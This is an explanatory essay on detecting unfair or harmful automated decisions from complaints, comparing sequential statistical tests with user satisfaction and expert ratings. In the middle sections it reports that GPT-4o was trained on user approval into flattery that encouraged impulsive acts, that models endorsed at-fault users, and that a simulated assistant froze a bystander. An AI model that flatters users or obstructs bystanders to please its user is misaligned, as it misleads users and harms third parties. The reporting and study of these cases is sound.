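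Mistaken complaints affect *b*, as does how readily people complain. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 120 of the applicants under 30, no more than average, and rightly refuses another 800 because many have little credit history. As before, 5 percent of wrongly refused applicants complain and 2.5 percent of rightly refused ones do, whatever their age. The under-30s then send 6 correct complaints and 20 mistaken ones, or 29 percent of the total. Their ratio is 1.44, although they suffer no excess harm and complain no more readily than anyone else in their position. The lender could instead compare their share of complaints with their share of refusals, which brings the ratio down to 0.94. But that comparison is about how often a group's refusals are wrong, not how often its applicants are wrongly refused.

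Mistaken complaints can also hide a disparity. Across all the lender's applicants, 5 percent of those it wrongly refused complain, as do 0.64 percent of everyone else (60 of 9,400). Suppose both rates are the same for every age group. If a share *i* of applicants under 30 suffered a wrong refusal, then

0.05*i* + 0.0064(1 − *i*) = 36 ÷ 2,000,

which gives an *i* of about 27 percent. That is roughly 530 people, and a relative risk of 4.4 instead of 2. The mistaken complaints arrive at the same low rate from every group, so the correct ones have to rise a long way before the total doubles. Dai and colleagues give a general version of this calculation for administrators who are willing to assume reporting rates and want to know how common a harm is within one group.

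Chance also affects the ratio. The margin of error around 40 percent of 90 complaints is about 10 percentage points, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. With a *b* of 1.25, the lower end implies a relative risk of at least 1.2 instead of 1.6. If the lender had received only ten complaints, four from people under 30, the ratio would still be 2, but the range would run from below 1 to above 3.

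### Checking after every report

Complaints arrive over months, and the lender would like to know about a problem as soon as the evidence is good enough. But ordinary statistical tests don't allow for recalculating whenever a complaint comes in. A test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm carries that risk each time someone runs it. A lender that tested each quarter's new complaints separately would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in five years, even if it treated every group equally. Rechecking all the complaints so far raises the risk more slowly, because each check mostly reuses old data, but a lender that keeps checking long enough will eventually get a false alarm.

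Dai and colleagues adapt two kinds of test that remain valid however often the administrator checks the results. One works like a bet. If the lender sets β at 1.25, it is testing whether people under 30 send more than 25 percent of complaints. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each complaint arrives, bets a fifth of the money that it will come from someone under 30. The odds are 3 to 1, which would be fair if the true share were exactly 25 percent. A win increases the money by 60 percent and a loss reduces it by 20 percent.

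If the true share is 25 percent or less, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 to one in ten. The lender can therefore look after every complaint and raise the alarm the first time the gambler has $10, and its risk of a false alarm will never exceed 10 percent in total. After 90 complaints, 36 of them from people under 30, the gambler has

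1.6³⁶ × 0.8⁵⁴ ≈ $130.

With a steady mix of complaints, the gambler's money would have passed $10 after about 43 of them. This example makes the method look a little better than it is, because a fifth happens to be the best fixed stake for these complaints, which nobody could have known beforehand. In Dai and colleagues' version, the gambler starts by betting nothing and adjusts the stake after each report.

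The other kind of test, a sequential Z-test, counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count crosses a threshold that rises as complaints come in. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for chance at every possible moment. After 90 complaints it is about 40, so the 36 from people under 30 would not be enough. A lender that had planned from the start to look only once, at 90 complaints, would have needed just 29. An approximate version of the test has a lower threshold, but its guarantee holds only when there are many reports, so Dai and colleagues don't let it raise an alarm until a minimum number have arrived.

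Testing many groups creates the same problem as testing many times. A lender that checks 29 groups has 29 chances of a false alarm. The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of groups, which raises the gambler's target from $10 to $290. The lender wouldn't yet flag people under 30, but it would need only about 15 more complaints in the same proportions to do so, because the gambler's winnings compound.

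An administrator testing very many groups may prefer to tolerate a few false alarms. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (Hankin and Bartroff, 2024) offers procedures that limit the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. They work even when the data for different groups overlap, as they would if the lender tested both "under 30" and "women under 30". In simulations, the procedures needed 45 to 65 percent less data on average than comparable tests with a fixed sample size. Hankin and Bartroff also applied them to Britain's Yellow Card reports on medicines.

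### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database that takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, took each group's share of the vaccinated population from government figures, and ran the tests on the reports in their original order. They allowed a 10 percent risk of any false alarm.

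With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports.

| Test | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Boys 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |
| Sequential Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |
| Approximate Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |

The later dates for boys make sense, since children aged 12 to 15 could not get the vaccine until May. Dai and colleagues also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. In about 80 of them, the betting test raised an alarm by the hundredth report, so the quick result didn't depend entirely on the order in which the reports arrived.

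The test found a disparity that doctors already knew about. *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis*, a medical review, gives an estimated rate of about 40 cases per million after the second dose for men under 30, compared with 2.4 per million for older men. That estimate also relies on VAERS, so it isn't fully independent confirmation, but Dai and colleagues cite a separate study from a large health care organisation.

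The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported several cases, particularly in younger men, on 17 May 2021, according to *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance findings in young adult patients with acute myocarditis*. The betting test would have raised the alarm eight weeks earlier, but only if someone had already decided to look at myocarditis. *Myocarditis associated with COVID-19 vaccination* dates the first reports of unexpectedly many cases, from Israel, Spain and the US, to February and March, so an alert official might have started the test in time. An official who wanted to monitor a thousand possible side effects at once would have had to raise the gambler's target a thousandfold, to $290,000. If the gambler kept winning at the same rate, reaching that target would take a little over twice as many myocarditis reports.

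An alarm is also a weaker finding than an official warning. Dai and colleagues set β to 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. If that assumption holds, the alarm shows that some of the young men really had myocarditis. It doesn't show that the vaccine caused it, because the test compares young men's share of reports with their share of vaccinations and doesn't account for how often they get myocarditis without the vaccine.

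*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* came to a similar result about speed. Sequential testing gave a signal for myocarditis in people aged 18 to 39 on 30 September 2021, more than five months before Korea's disease control agency announced a causal link on 14 March 2022. This study, too, looked back at an effect its researchers already knew about.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

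Lending is closer to the courier's case, but Dai and colleagues had no complaints from borrowers, so they simulated them using federal records of 2019 applications to three of the largest mortgage lenders. They wanted to detect one harm, the refusal of applicants with healthy debt-to-income ratios, meaning that debt payments took up a modest share of their income. They sorted applicants into 115 groups by combination of sex, race and age, and tried three patterns of reporting. In the first, 90 percent of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10 percent of those with the worst finances did. In the second, everyone complained. In the third, people with the worst finances were the most likely to complain.

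The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orders. "Actual risk" is the true relative risk of the group the test flagged first.

| Who mostly complains | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Actual risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

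The first alarm came soonest when the complaints were least reliable, so an administrator shouldn't treat a quick alarm as a sign of severe harm. With a higher β, the tests flagged worse-affected groups but needed far more reports, and in one case the test had still not finished after 40,000. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β, since the tests can validly be rerun on the same reports with a higher one.

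Even 638 reports is a lot for a smaller lender. The courier's lender gets 90 complaints from 10,000 applications, so it would need about 71,000 applications to collect 638.

The results are better than the theory guarantees. When everyone complained, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average. With a β of 1.2 and a *b* of 2.3, the formula guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.52, which is not evidence of harm. The flagged groups nevertheless had an average relative risk of 1.65. In these data, the groups that lenders refused most often evidently also tended to have many refusals among people with healthy finances, but this might not be true of another lender's applicants. The approximate Z-test did go wrong once, when β was 1.6 and complaints came mostly from people with poor finances. The groups it flagged first in that case had an average relative risk of only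 1.05.

This disparity, too, was known in advance. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), published by the news outlet The Markup, had analysed 2.4 million applications from the same year. After accounting for income, debt and other factors, it found that the odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for White ones, and 1.4 times as high for Latino applicants. Lenders objected that the public data left out credit scores. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, included them and still estimated that Black applicants were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be refused.

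Credit scores matter for the simulation because someone can have modest debts but a terrible repayment record. Some of the "harmed" applicants may therefore have been people any careful lender would refuse. The test found groups with unusually many refusals of a certain kind, but an investigator would still have to check how many of those refusals were wrong.

### When nobody has the denominator

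An outside body often doesn't know how many people applied to each lender, so it can't calculate μ_G⁰. American mortgages are an exception, because the CFPB keeps records of individual applications to all but the smaller lenders. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because they usually receive reports of side effects without a reliable count of who took each medicine. They commonly use disproportionality analysis, which compares the reports about one drug with those about all the others. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard measures.

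Suppose a regulator has 90 complaints about the courier's lender and 900 about other lenders. Someone else's debt is the problem in 27 of the 90 and in 90 of the 900. The proportional reporting ratio is

(27 ÷ 90) ÷ (90 ÷ 900) = 3.

The lender would qualify for a closer look under a common rule in drug safety, which applies when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a standard statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

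But the ratio measures the mix of complaints, not the risk to applicants. If the lender began answering its phone faster and the other 63 complaints fell to 33, the ratio would rise to 4.5 even with no more mix-ups. Complaints in the comparison group can also hide a problem, which drug-safety researchers call masking. If 360 people sent copied complaints about strangers' debts to the other lenders, the ratio would drop to 0.84 and the courier's lender would look better than average.

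Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat disproportionality as a first screen, after which a clinician must read the reports. They advise against using it to compare the safety of different drugs, and the same objection applies to using it to rank lenders. Researchers often ignore such advice. A review of 100 published analyses found that many overstated the evidence for a causal link, handled bias poorly or drew unjustified conclusions about treatment. Another review, of 92 studies, found that most had not properly accounted for the number of tests they ran. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, warn that misread results cause unjustified alarm and make real signals harder to find.

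Anyone with usable figures for how many people in each group a company makes decisions about should prefer the comparison with the reference population, since a change in complaints about other companies can't affect it. Lenders and developers have an advantage over outsiders because they have these figures. A regulator could remove much of that advantage by making companies publish them.

### Estimating who reports

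The comparison with the reference population still depends on *b*, and sometimes the reports themselves contain information about it. When several people can report the same problem, such as the fallen trees that Liu and colleagues studied, how quickly repeat reports arrive shows how readily people in an area report.

Imagine that delivery robots break down and block the pavement until the company collects them. In the city centre, residents send 20 further reports over a total of 50 robot-days between the first report and collection. In a suburb they send 5 over the same total. The estimated reporting rates are

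20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 a day and 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 a day,

so the average wait for a first report is 2.5 days in the centre and 10 in the suburb. If reports arrive independently at these rates, a robot that stays for five days has an 86 percent chance of attracting at least one report in the centre and a 39 percent chance in the suburb. The company would hear about more than twice as many of its broken robots in the centre even if equal numbers broke down in both places.

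The count has to begin after the first report, because nobody knows when the robot stopped working and unreported robots never enter the data. The end point also matters, because if the company stopped counting just before each second report, it would always count zero.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when the damage happened. They estimated that residents took an average of 2.2 days to report one kind of hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. The method requires people to report independently, so it suits problems in public places and not private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. The city must also record which reports describe the same problem and share those records with researchers.

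A loan refusal is private, so the lender has to estimate *b* another way. It could recheck a random sample of refusals from each age group, estimate how many people it wrongly refused, and compare that with the number who complained. Such a sample measures relative risk directly, but the lender can't afford to run one every week, so complaints are still useful. If the sample shows that people under 30 send 1.25 times as many complaints per wrong refusal as average, the lender can use 1.25 as its *b* and monitor complaints until the next sample.

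That works only while reporting behaviour stays the same, and an administrator may change it on purpose. In a 2025 workshop abstract, Dai and colleagues consider how to reward people for good reports while also drawing reliable conclusions from them. The two aims can conflict. Suppose the lender starts paying $20 for every complaint that proves correct, and the money appeals mainly to younger applicants. Their share of complaints would rise even though the model had not changed, and the old *b* would be too low. The abstract describes work in progress and sets out models and questions.

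### Copies and campaigns

Both sequential tests allow for chance but not for people acting together. Suppose applicants under 30 suffer no excess harm and send 18 of the 90 complaints, exactly their share. A student website then publishes a template, and another 30 applicants in that age group send it in. The group now accounts for 48 of 120 complaints, or 40 percent. With the same bets as before, the gambler ends up with about $660, compared with $130 in the earlier case. The lender would flag people under 30 even if it were testing 29 groups.

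Dai and colleagues assume for simplicity that reports are independent draws from a fixed distribution, though they note that other models would work too. The betting test is valid as long as the chance of the next report coming from an unharmed group never exceeds β times the group's share of the population, whatever reports have already arrived. A campaign breaks that condition because, once the first few template letters come in, the next complaint is very likely to be another.

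The lender can easily remove duplicate complaints that share an application number. Duplicates are harder to find in large databases without such a number. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new duplicate detector for VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of 44 million reports on medicines and vaccines. When the detector identified two vaccine reports as duplicates, it was right 92 percent of the time. For other medicines it was right only 54 percent of the time, up from 41 percent with the previous method. It also missed between 14 and 60 percent of the known duplicates among the non-vaccine reports, depending on the test set.

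Software that removes duplicate reports can also delete real evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that vaccination campaigns aimed at similar people produce many similar reports that are not duplicates. Even so, *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, a study of the US drug-safety database, concludes that removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than leaving them all in.

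Removing duplicates wouldn't solve the problem with the student website, because the 30 letters come from 30 different people, and some of them may well be right. The lender could run the test with and without the template letters and recheck a random sample of the cases behind them. If the alarm depends entirely on the letters, the lender shouldn't conclude that people under 30 suffer more harm until it has the results of the recheck.

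### Harm that falls on everyone

A test that compares groups can't detect a fault that affects every group equally. Suppose a new version of the model raises wrong refusals from 600 to 1,200, spread evenly over all applicants, while right refusals stay at 2,400. At the usual reporting rates, complaints would rise from 90 to 120, but each group would send the same share as before, so comparing groups would show no change. The lender might notice the extra 30 complaints, though a news story about the model could produce as large an increase. Rechecking a random sample of refusals would reveal the change much more clearly, since a third of them would now be wrong instead of a fifth.

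Very large groups are also hard to flag. No group can send more than 100 percent of the complaints, so one that makes up 60 percent of applicants can't have a ratio above 1.67. With a β of 2, the test could never flag it. Small groups can reach high ratios, but showing this convincingly takes many more complaints. If people under 30 were 1 percent of applicants instead of 20 percent, and sent 2 percent of complaints, the gambler would need about 1,200 complaints to reach $10, compared with 43 in the original example.

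Some harm that seems to fall on everyone is concentrated in a group that nobody thought to define. Dai and colleagues point out that groups don't have to be demographic, and that a vaccine test could compare batches to find a badly made one. The lender could group applicants by the credit bureau that supplied their file, or by the version of the model that scored them. The courier's problem might be equally common among young and old applicants. But if a bureau that supplies 30 percent of the files accounts for 60 percent of the complaints, the lender has good reason to examine how that bureau matches names to records.

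## Comparison with user satisfaction and expert ratings

Besides reading complaints, the lender can ask its loan officers how satisfied they are with its model and pay credit specialists to review a sample of refusals. Both are easier to arrange than contacting refused applicants, but both are likely to make the model look better than it is.

Suppose the specialists read the files of 300 refused applicants chosen at random. In 20 of the 30 justified complaints, the cause was a default in the applicant's file that belonged to someone else, which the specialists couldn't tell from the file alone. If the same proportion holds for all 600 wrong refusals, 400 come from errors in the files and 200 from errors by the model. The specialists would then find about 20 wrong refusals in their sample, or 7 percent. The phone survey, which asked applicants about their files, found 60, or 20 percent.

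| | Affected people | Users | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks at the lender | Refused applicants | Loan officers | Credit specialists |
| What they can see | Their own history, and what the refusal cost them | The score, the interface and the time it saves | Many files, and how the model treated similar cases |
| What they gain | A loan, if the complaint succeeds | Less work | A fee, and perhaps more work from the lender |
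| What they tend to miss | Errors in their favour, and how others fared | Harm to people they never meet | Facts that aren't in the file |

### Training on approval

Companies also use user satisfaction to train chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a model a prompt, collects its answers and scores them with several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

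A model trained this way can raise its score by pleasing the user. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the other signals and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* in the total, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

which happens as soon as *w* exceeds one third. The developer may never have wanted a flattering model, but a small change in the weights can produce one.

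In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it too flattering. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the company changed several things at once, it is unclear from its account how much the ratings contributed.

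Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". None of the tests that decided launches measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' response and began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

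OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Its second added tests for flattery, an opt-in group of early testers, and a commitment to block a launch on experts' judgment even when the metrics look good. These are sensible ways to protect users. But the GPT‑4o update had also fuelled users' anger and encouraged them to act impulsively, and none of the remedies involves asking the people affected by that anger or those actions.

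### Advice about someone who isn't there

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects disputes in which only one side is talking to the AI. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases on average.

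Companies have since released newer models, but the researchers also ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how people react to flattery. Those results depend less on the model. In the first two experiments, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of the user's behaviour. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on a seven-point scale.

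| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one. Yet people rated the flattering replies more highly and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. A company that tested the two chatbots on its users would therefore choose the flattering one, even though it made people less likely to apologise to the other person.

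Labeling replies as AI-written doesn't solve the problem, because people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it but were influenced by it just as much. This may be partly because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more contrite. They also measured what people intended to do, and many intended apologies never happen. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title adds that the live chats were deliberately about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, where opinions are easier to shift.

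Most importantly, the researchers heard only one side of each real conflict. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case their reluctance to apologise did no harm. An evaluator could recruit pairs of people who had fallen out, let one of them consult the chatbot, and ask both a week later how they were getting along. The answer from the person who didn't consult the chatbot would be a solicited report from an affected person, evidence that user ratings leave out.

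### Assistants that get in the way

An AI agent can affect other people directly, without persuading its user of anything. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this in small grid worlds where an assistant helps one simulated person, the user, but not another, the bystander. Each walks towards a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Boxes block the way, and the assistant can move them.

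The researchers measure a person's "empowerment", meaning how much their actions determine where they end up. They calculate it as the mutual information between the person's next few actions and the resulting state, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. Suppose a bystander picks one of four directions at random. If each leads to a different square, the choice carries 2 bits of information about where the bystander will be. The information falls to 1.5 bits if boxes block two of the directions, and to zero if boxes block all four, because the bystander can't move.

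Yang and colleagues add up empowerment over a whole run, counting later steps for less, and call the bystander's total *J*. Bystander disempowerment is then

*D* = *J*(reference assistant) − *J*(trained assistant),

where the reference assistant acts at random. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if *D* is above zero, so by this definition even a tiny loss counts.

Some assistants worked out the user's goal and helped the user reach it, while others tried to maximise the user's empowerment without guessing at a goal. The researchers tested each objective at four levels of capability, with 100 random layouts per level, and counted the layouts in which the bystander was left worse off.

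| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. When it could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring assistant did so whenever the bystander moved near the user, perhaps because the bystander's movements looked like noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other kind of assistant had learned to expect a bystander who wandered at random, so it had less reason to intervene. A more capable assistant was therefore not always worse for the bystander.

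Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on what it is compared with. In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box because this wouldn't help the user. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant, but this counts as disempowerment because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident.

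The percentages come from simulated people on a five-by-five grid, so they don't predict how often real agents will obstruct anyone, but they do show why users' satisfaction is poor evidence of how bystanders are affected. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A user would probably rate the new assistant lower than the original.

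### Whose ratings shape a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer pools their choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a model that picks a rater at random for each question and does what that rater would choose. The second model picks only from the raters, so if they are all loan officers, it never picks a loan applicant.

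The same work defines a "participation alignment externality", which is the effect on one person's welfare of including another person's data in training. To calculate it, a developer trains the model on everybody's ratings, trains it again without person *n*, and compares how well the two versions serve person *m*:

Γ(*n*, *m*) = *U*ₘ(with *n*) − *U*ₘ(without *n*).

The definition assumes that people's preferences are linear, so that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of the features of the model's behaviour. Suppose a lender's model differs only in speed and care, and that including an impatient officer's ratings raises speed by 0.2 and lowers care by 0.2. The courier cares three times as much about care as about speed. The officer's externality on the courier is

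(1 × 0.2) + (3 × −0.2) = −0.4.

It is +0.4 for a colleague with the opposite priorities. The officer did nothing wrong by giving honest ratings, but they helped one person and harmed the other.

Including a rater can make others worse off, but this negative externality is not a good reason to exclude that person. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied the preferences of 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers. Training on their pooled preferences left some of them worse off than they would have been with a model that chose between answers at random. The researchers then required the model to keep everyone above a minimum level of welfare. This protected the people who had been worst off but lowered average welfare, and including one of the people who needed protection had a large negative effect on everyone else. A developer that removed raters with negative externalities could remove the people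 it had served worst.

The measure also needs a lot of data about each person. The researchers split each person's choices into random halves and calculated the externalities twice. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 in a kidney-allocation dataset with about 480 choices per person, but only 0.46 in a food-donation dataset with 45. A developer would have no data about the courier, who has never rated anything, unless it asked for some.

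### Patients and clinicians judge the same messages

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Clinicians use the software and patients receive the messages, so researchers can show both groups the same text and compare their judgments.

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from GPT-4o and two specialists in weight-loss surgery to 200 real questions from patients in Germany. Another specialist, who didn't know which answers came from the AI, checked all the answers. Then 189 patients rated them, also without knowing the source.

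| | GPT-4o | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who preferred these answers | 64.9% | 18.5% |
| Patients' rating for completeness, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Patients' rating for empathy, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Answers the specialist corrected | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Patients and the specialist agreed more than the last row suggests. On easy and medium questions, the specialist gave top marks for overall quality to GPT-4o's answers more often than to the doctors' answers. The difference in corrections, 13 answers against 9, could easily be chance. But the specialist found the two sets about equally complete, whereas patients saw a large difference. GPT-4o's answers were more than twice as long, and patients may have mistaken length for completeness.

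The specialist also noticed problems that patients were unlikely to recognize. One of GPT-4o's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. Another described gastric banding as an alternative to other operations, although surgeons now rarely use it because of complications and poorer results. That answer was clear and polite, and nothing in it would alert a patient to the problem. Most patients in a survey like this one would not see a given dangerous answer, because each rated the answers to only ten of the 200 questions.

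Other research has found such errors too. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that clinicians found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live hospital pilots edited nearly all AI drafts before sending them.

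Patients know things about their own questions that a specialist doesn't. One person in the German study asked whether they could fast during Ramadan after a gastric bypass. Both the doctor and GPT-4o advised against it. A specialist can judge whether that advice is medically sound, but only the patient knows what it would mean not to fast while the rest of the family does, or whether they are likely to fast anyway and need advice on doing so safely.

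The public and clinicians may also differ on which AI answers are best, though the evidence for this is weak. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 members of the public rated replies to real patients' questions. They gave AI replies 3.96 out of 5 and clinicians' replies 3.05. They liked the AI's answers about heart problems best, while clinicians gave their highest marks for quality and empathy to its answers about hormonal conditions. But the public's scores for the two topics were only 0.09 apart, well within the margin of error. The clearer result is that clinicians' replies were much shorter than the AI's, at about 250 characters compared with nearly 1,500, and that people preferred the longer ones.

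Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people, nearly all past or current patients of one American health system. They varied both who had written a message and who participants were told had written it. People were 0.30 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, when AI had written the message, but 0.13 points less satisfied when told that AI had written it than when told that a human had. A hospital that cared only about satisfaction would therefore have AI write its messages and sign them with a doctor's name. Cavalier and colleagues reject that conclusion because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from.

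None of these studies asked people what happened after they followed the advice. The public raters in Kim's study weren't the patients who had asked the questions, and Cavalier's respondents read invented scenarios. Their ratings are closer to first impressions than to reports of harm. A hospital could learn more by contacting patients a month after they received a message and asking what they did and how it turned out.

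### Raters from the groups that abuse targets

With abusive posts, it is less obvious who the expert is. Platforms train classifiers on posts that paid raters have labelled toxic or harmless, and usually choose those raters without regard to identity. A member of the group a post attacks may recognise an insult that other raters miss.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) set out a way to test this. The researchers recruited separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group from neither community to label posts related to those communities. They chose the term "African American" partly because it made the pool more likely to include speakers of African American English. Speakers of a dialect may recognise a friendly phrase that outsiders mistake for an insult, so they can prevent wrongful removals as well as catch abuse.

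An invented example shows how much the mix of raters can matter. Suppose 90 percent of people in the targeted group recognise a certain coded insult, but only 20 percent of others do. If a tenth of all raters belong to the group, the chance that a randomly chosen rater flags the post is

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.27.

A platform that takes the majority view of five random raters would label the post toxic only 13 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if all five raters came from the targeted group. Most random panels contain at most one member of that group, so its view has little effect on the result. Adding more random raters would make this worse, since the majority would reflect the average view more reliably.

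A disagreement between pools of raters doesn't show which one is right, because no independent record settles whether a post is abusive. Members of a group can disagree, and some may object to fair criticism. The platform still has to decide what its rule covers. But if the rule is meant to protect people from insults aimed at them, it makes little sense to leave that decision mostly to people who don't recognise the insult.

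### When affected people are wrong

A serious objection to relying on affected people's judgment is that they may be content with a decision that harms them. Suppose 200 of the lender's 7,000 approved applicants can't afford their repayments. On the day they get the money, they will probably be among its most satisfied customers. A specialist who compares their income with their debts could see the problem at once, but the applicants may not notice it for a year.

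Medical advice carries the same risk. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians judged 150 answers from an AI model and classed 44 percent as low in accuracy. Members of the public rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers, and said they would be inclined to follow them. These included some that most of the physicians rated as "maybe" accurate, so not all of them were wrong. Newer models are also more accurate. But patients who can't tell good advice from bad won't report the bad advice unless they later connect it with something that went wrong.

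People also object to justified decisions. Two-thirds of the lender's complaints come from applicants it was right to refuse, and outcome favourability bias can lead refused people to call the model unfair even when it has followed reasonable rules. The other person in a quarrel would likewise have an interest in calling the chatbot's advice one-sided, so their complaint wouldn't prove that the advice was bad.

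These objections are strongest when the question is technical or depends on other people's cases. For example, a refused loan applicant can't find out whether someone with the same income and a different name would have got the loan, but specialists can, by changing the name on an application and running the model again.

The objections are much weaker when the question is what a decision was like to live through. A statistician in Amsterdam can count a needless welfare investigation as a false positive, but expertise with the data won't reveal how humiliating it was for the person investigated, who may have had a stranger at the door asking to look around the bedroom. Experts can also be swayed by presentation. Shekar and colleagues found that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

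### Learning from disagreement

Disagreement between users, experts and affected people is most useful when it shows an evaluator where to look. Suppose the lender's specialists read the files behind all 90 complaints. They spot the ten refusals that the model misjudged and uphold the other 80. But 20 of those 80 are also wrong, because the files contain somebody else's default. Checking all 80 against outside documents would cost $8,000 and recover loans worth $6,000.

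Suppose 25 of those 80 applicants said a specific entry wasn't theirs, and 20 are right. Checking only those 25 costs $2,500 and recovers the same $6,000. The specialist can be right that the file justifies the refusal, and the applicant can be right that the file is wrong. The lender learns from their disagreement that the file itself needs checking, which it wouldn't have learned from either alone.

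Agreement between reviewers can be weak evidence that a decision was right. If a loan officer and a specialist both agree with a loan refusal after reading the same faulty file, their opinions aren't two independent confirmations.

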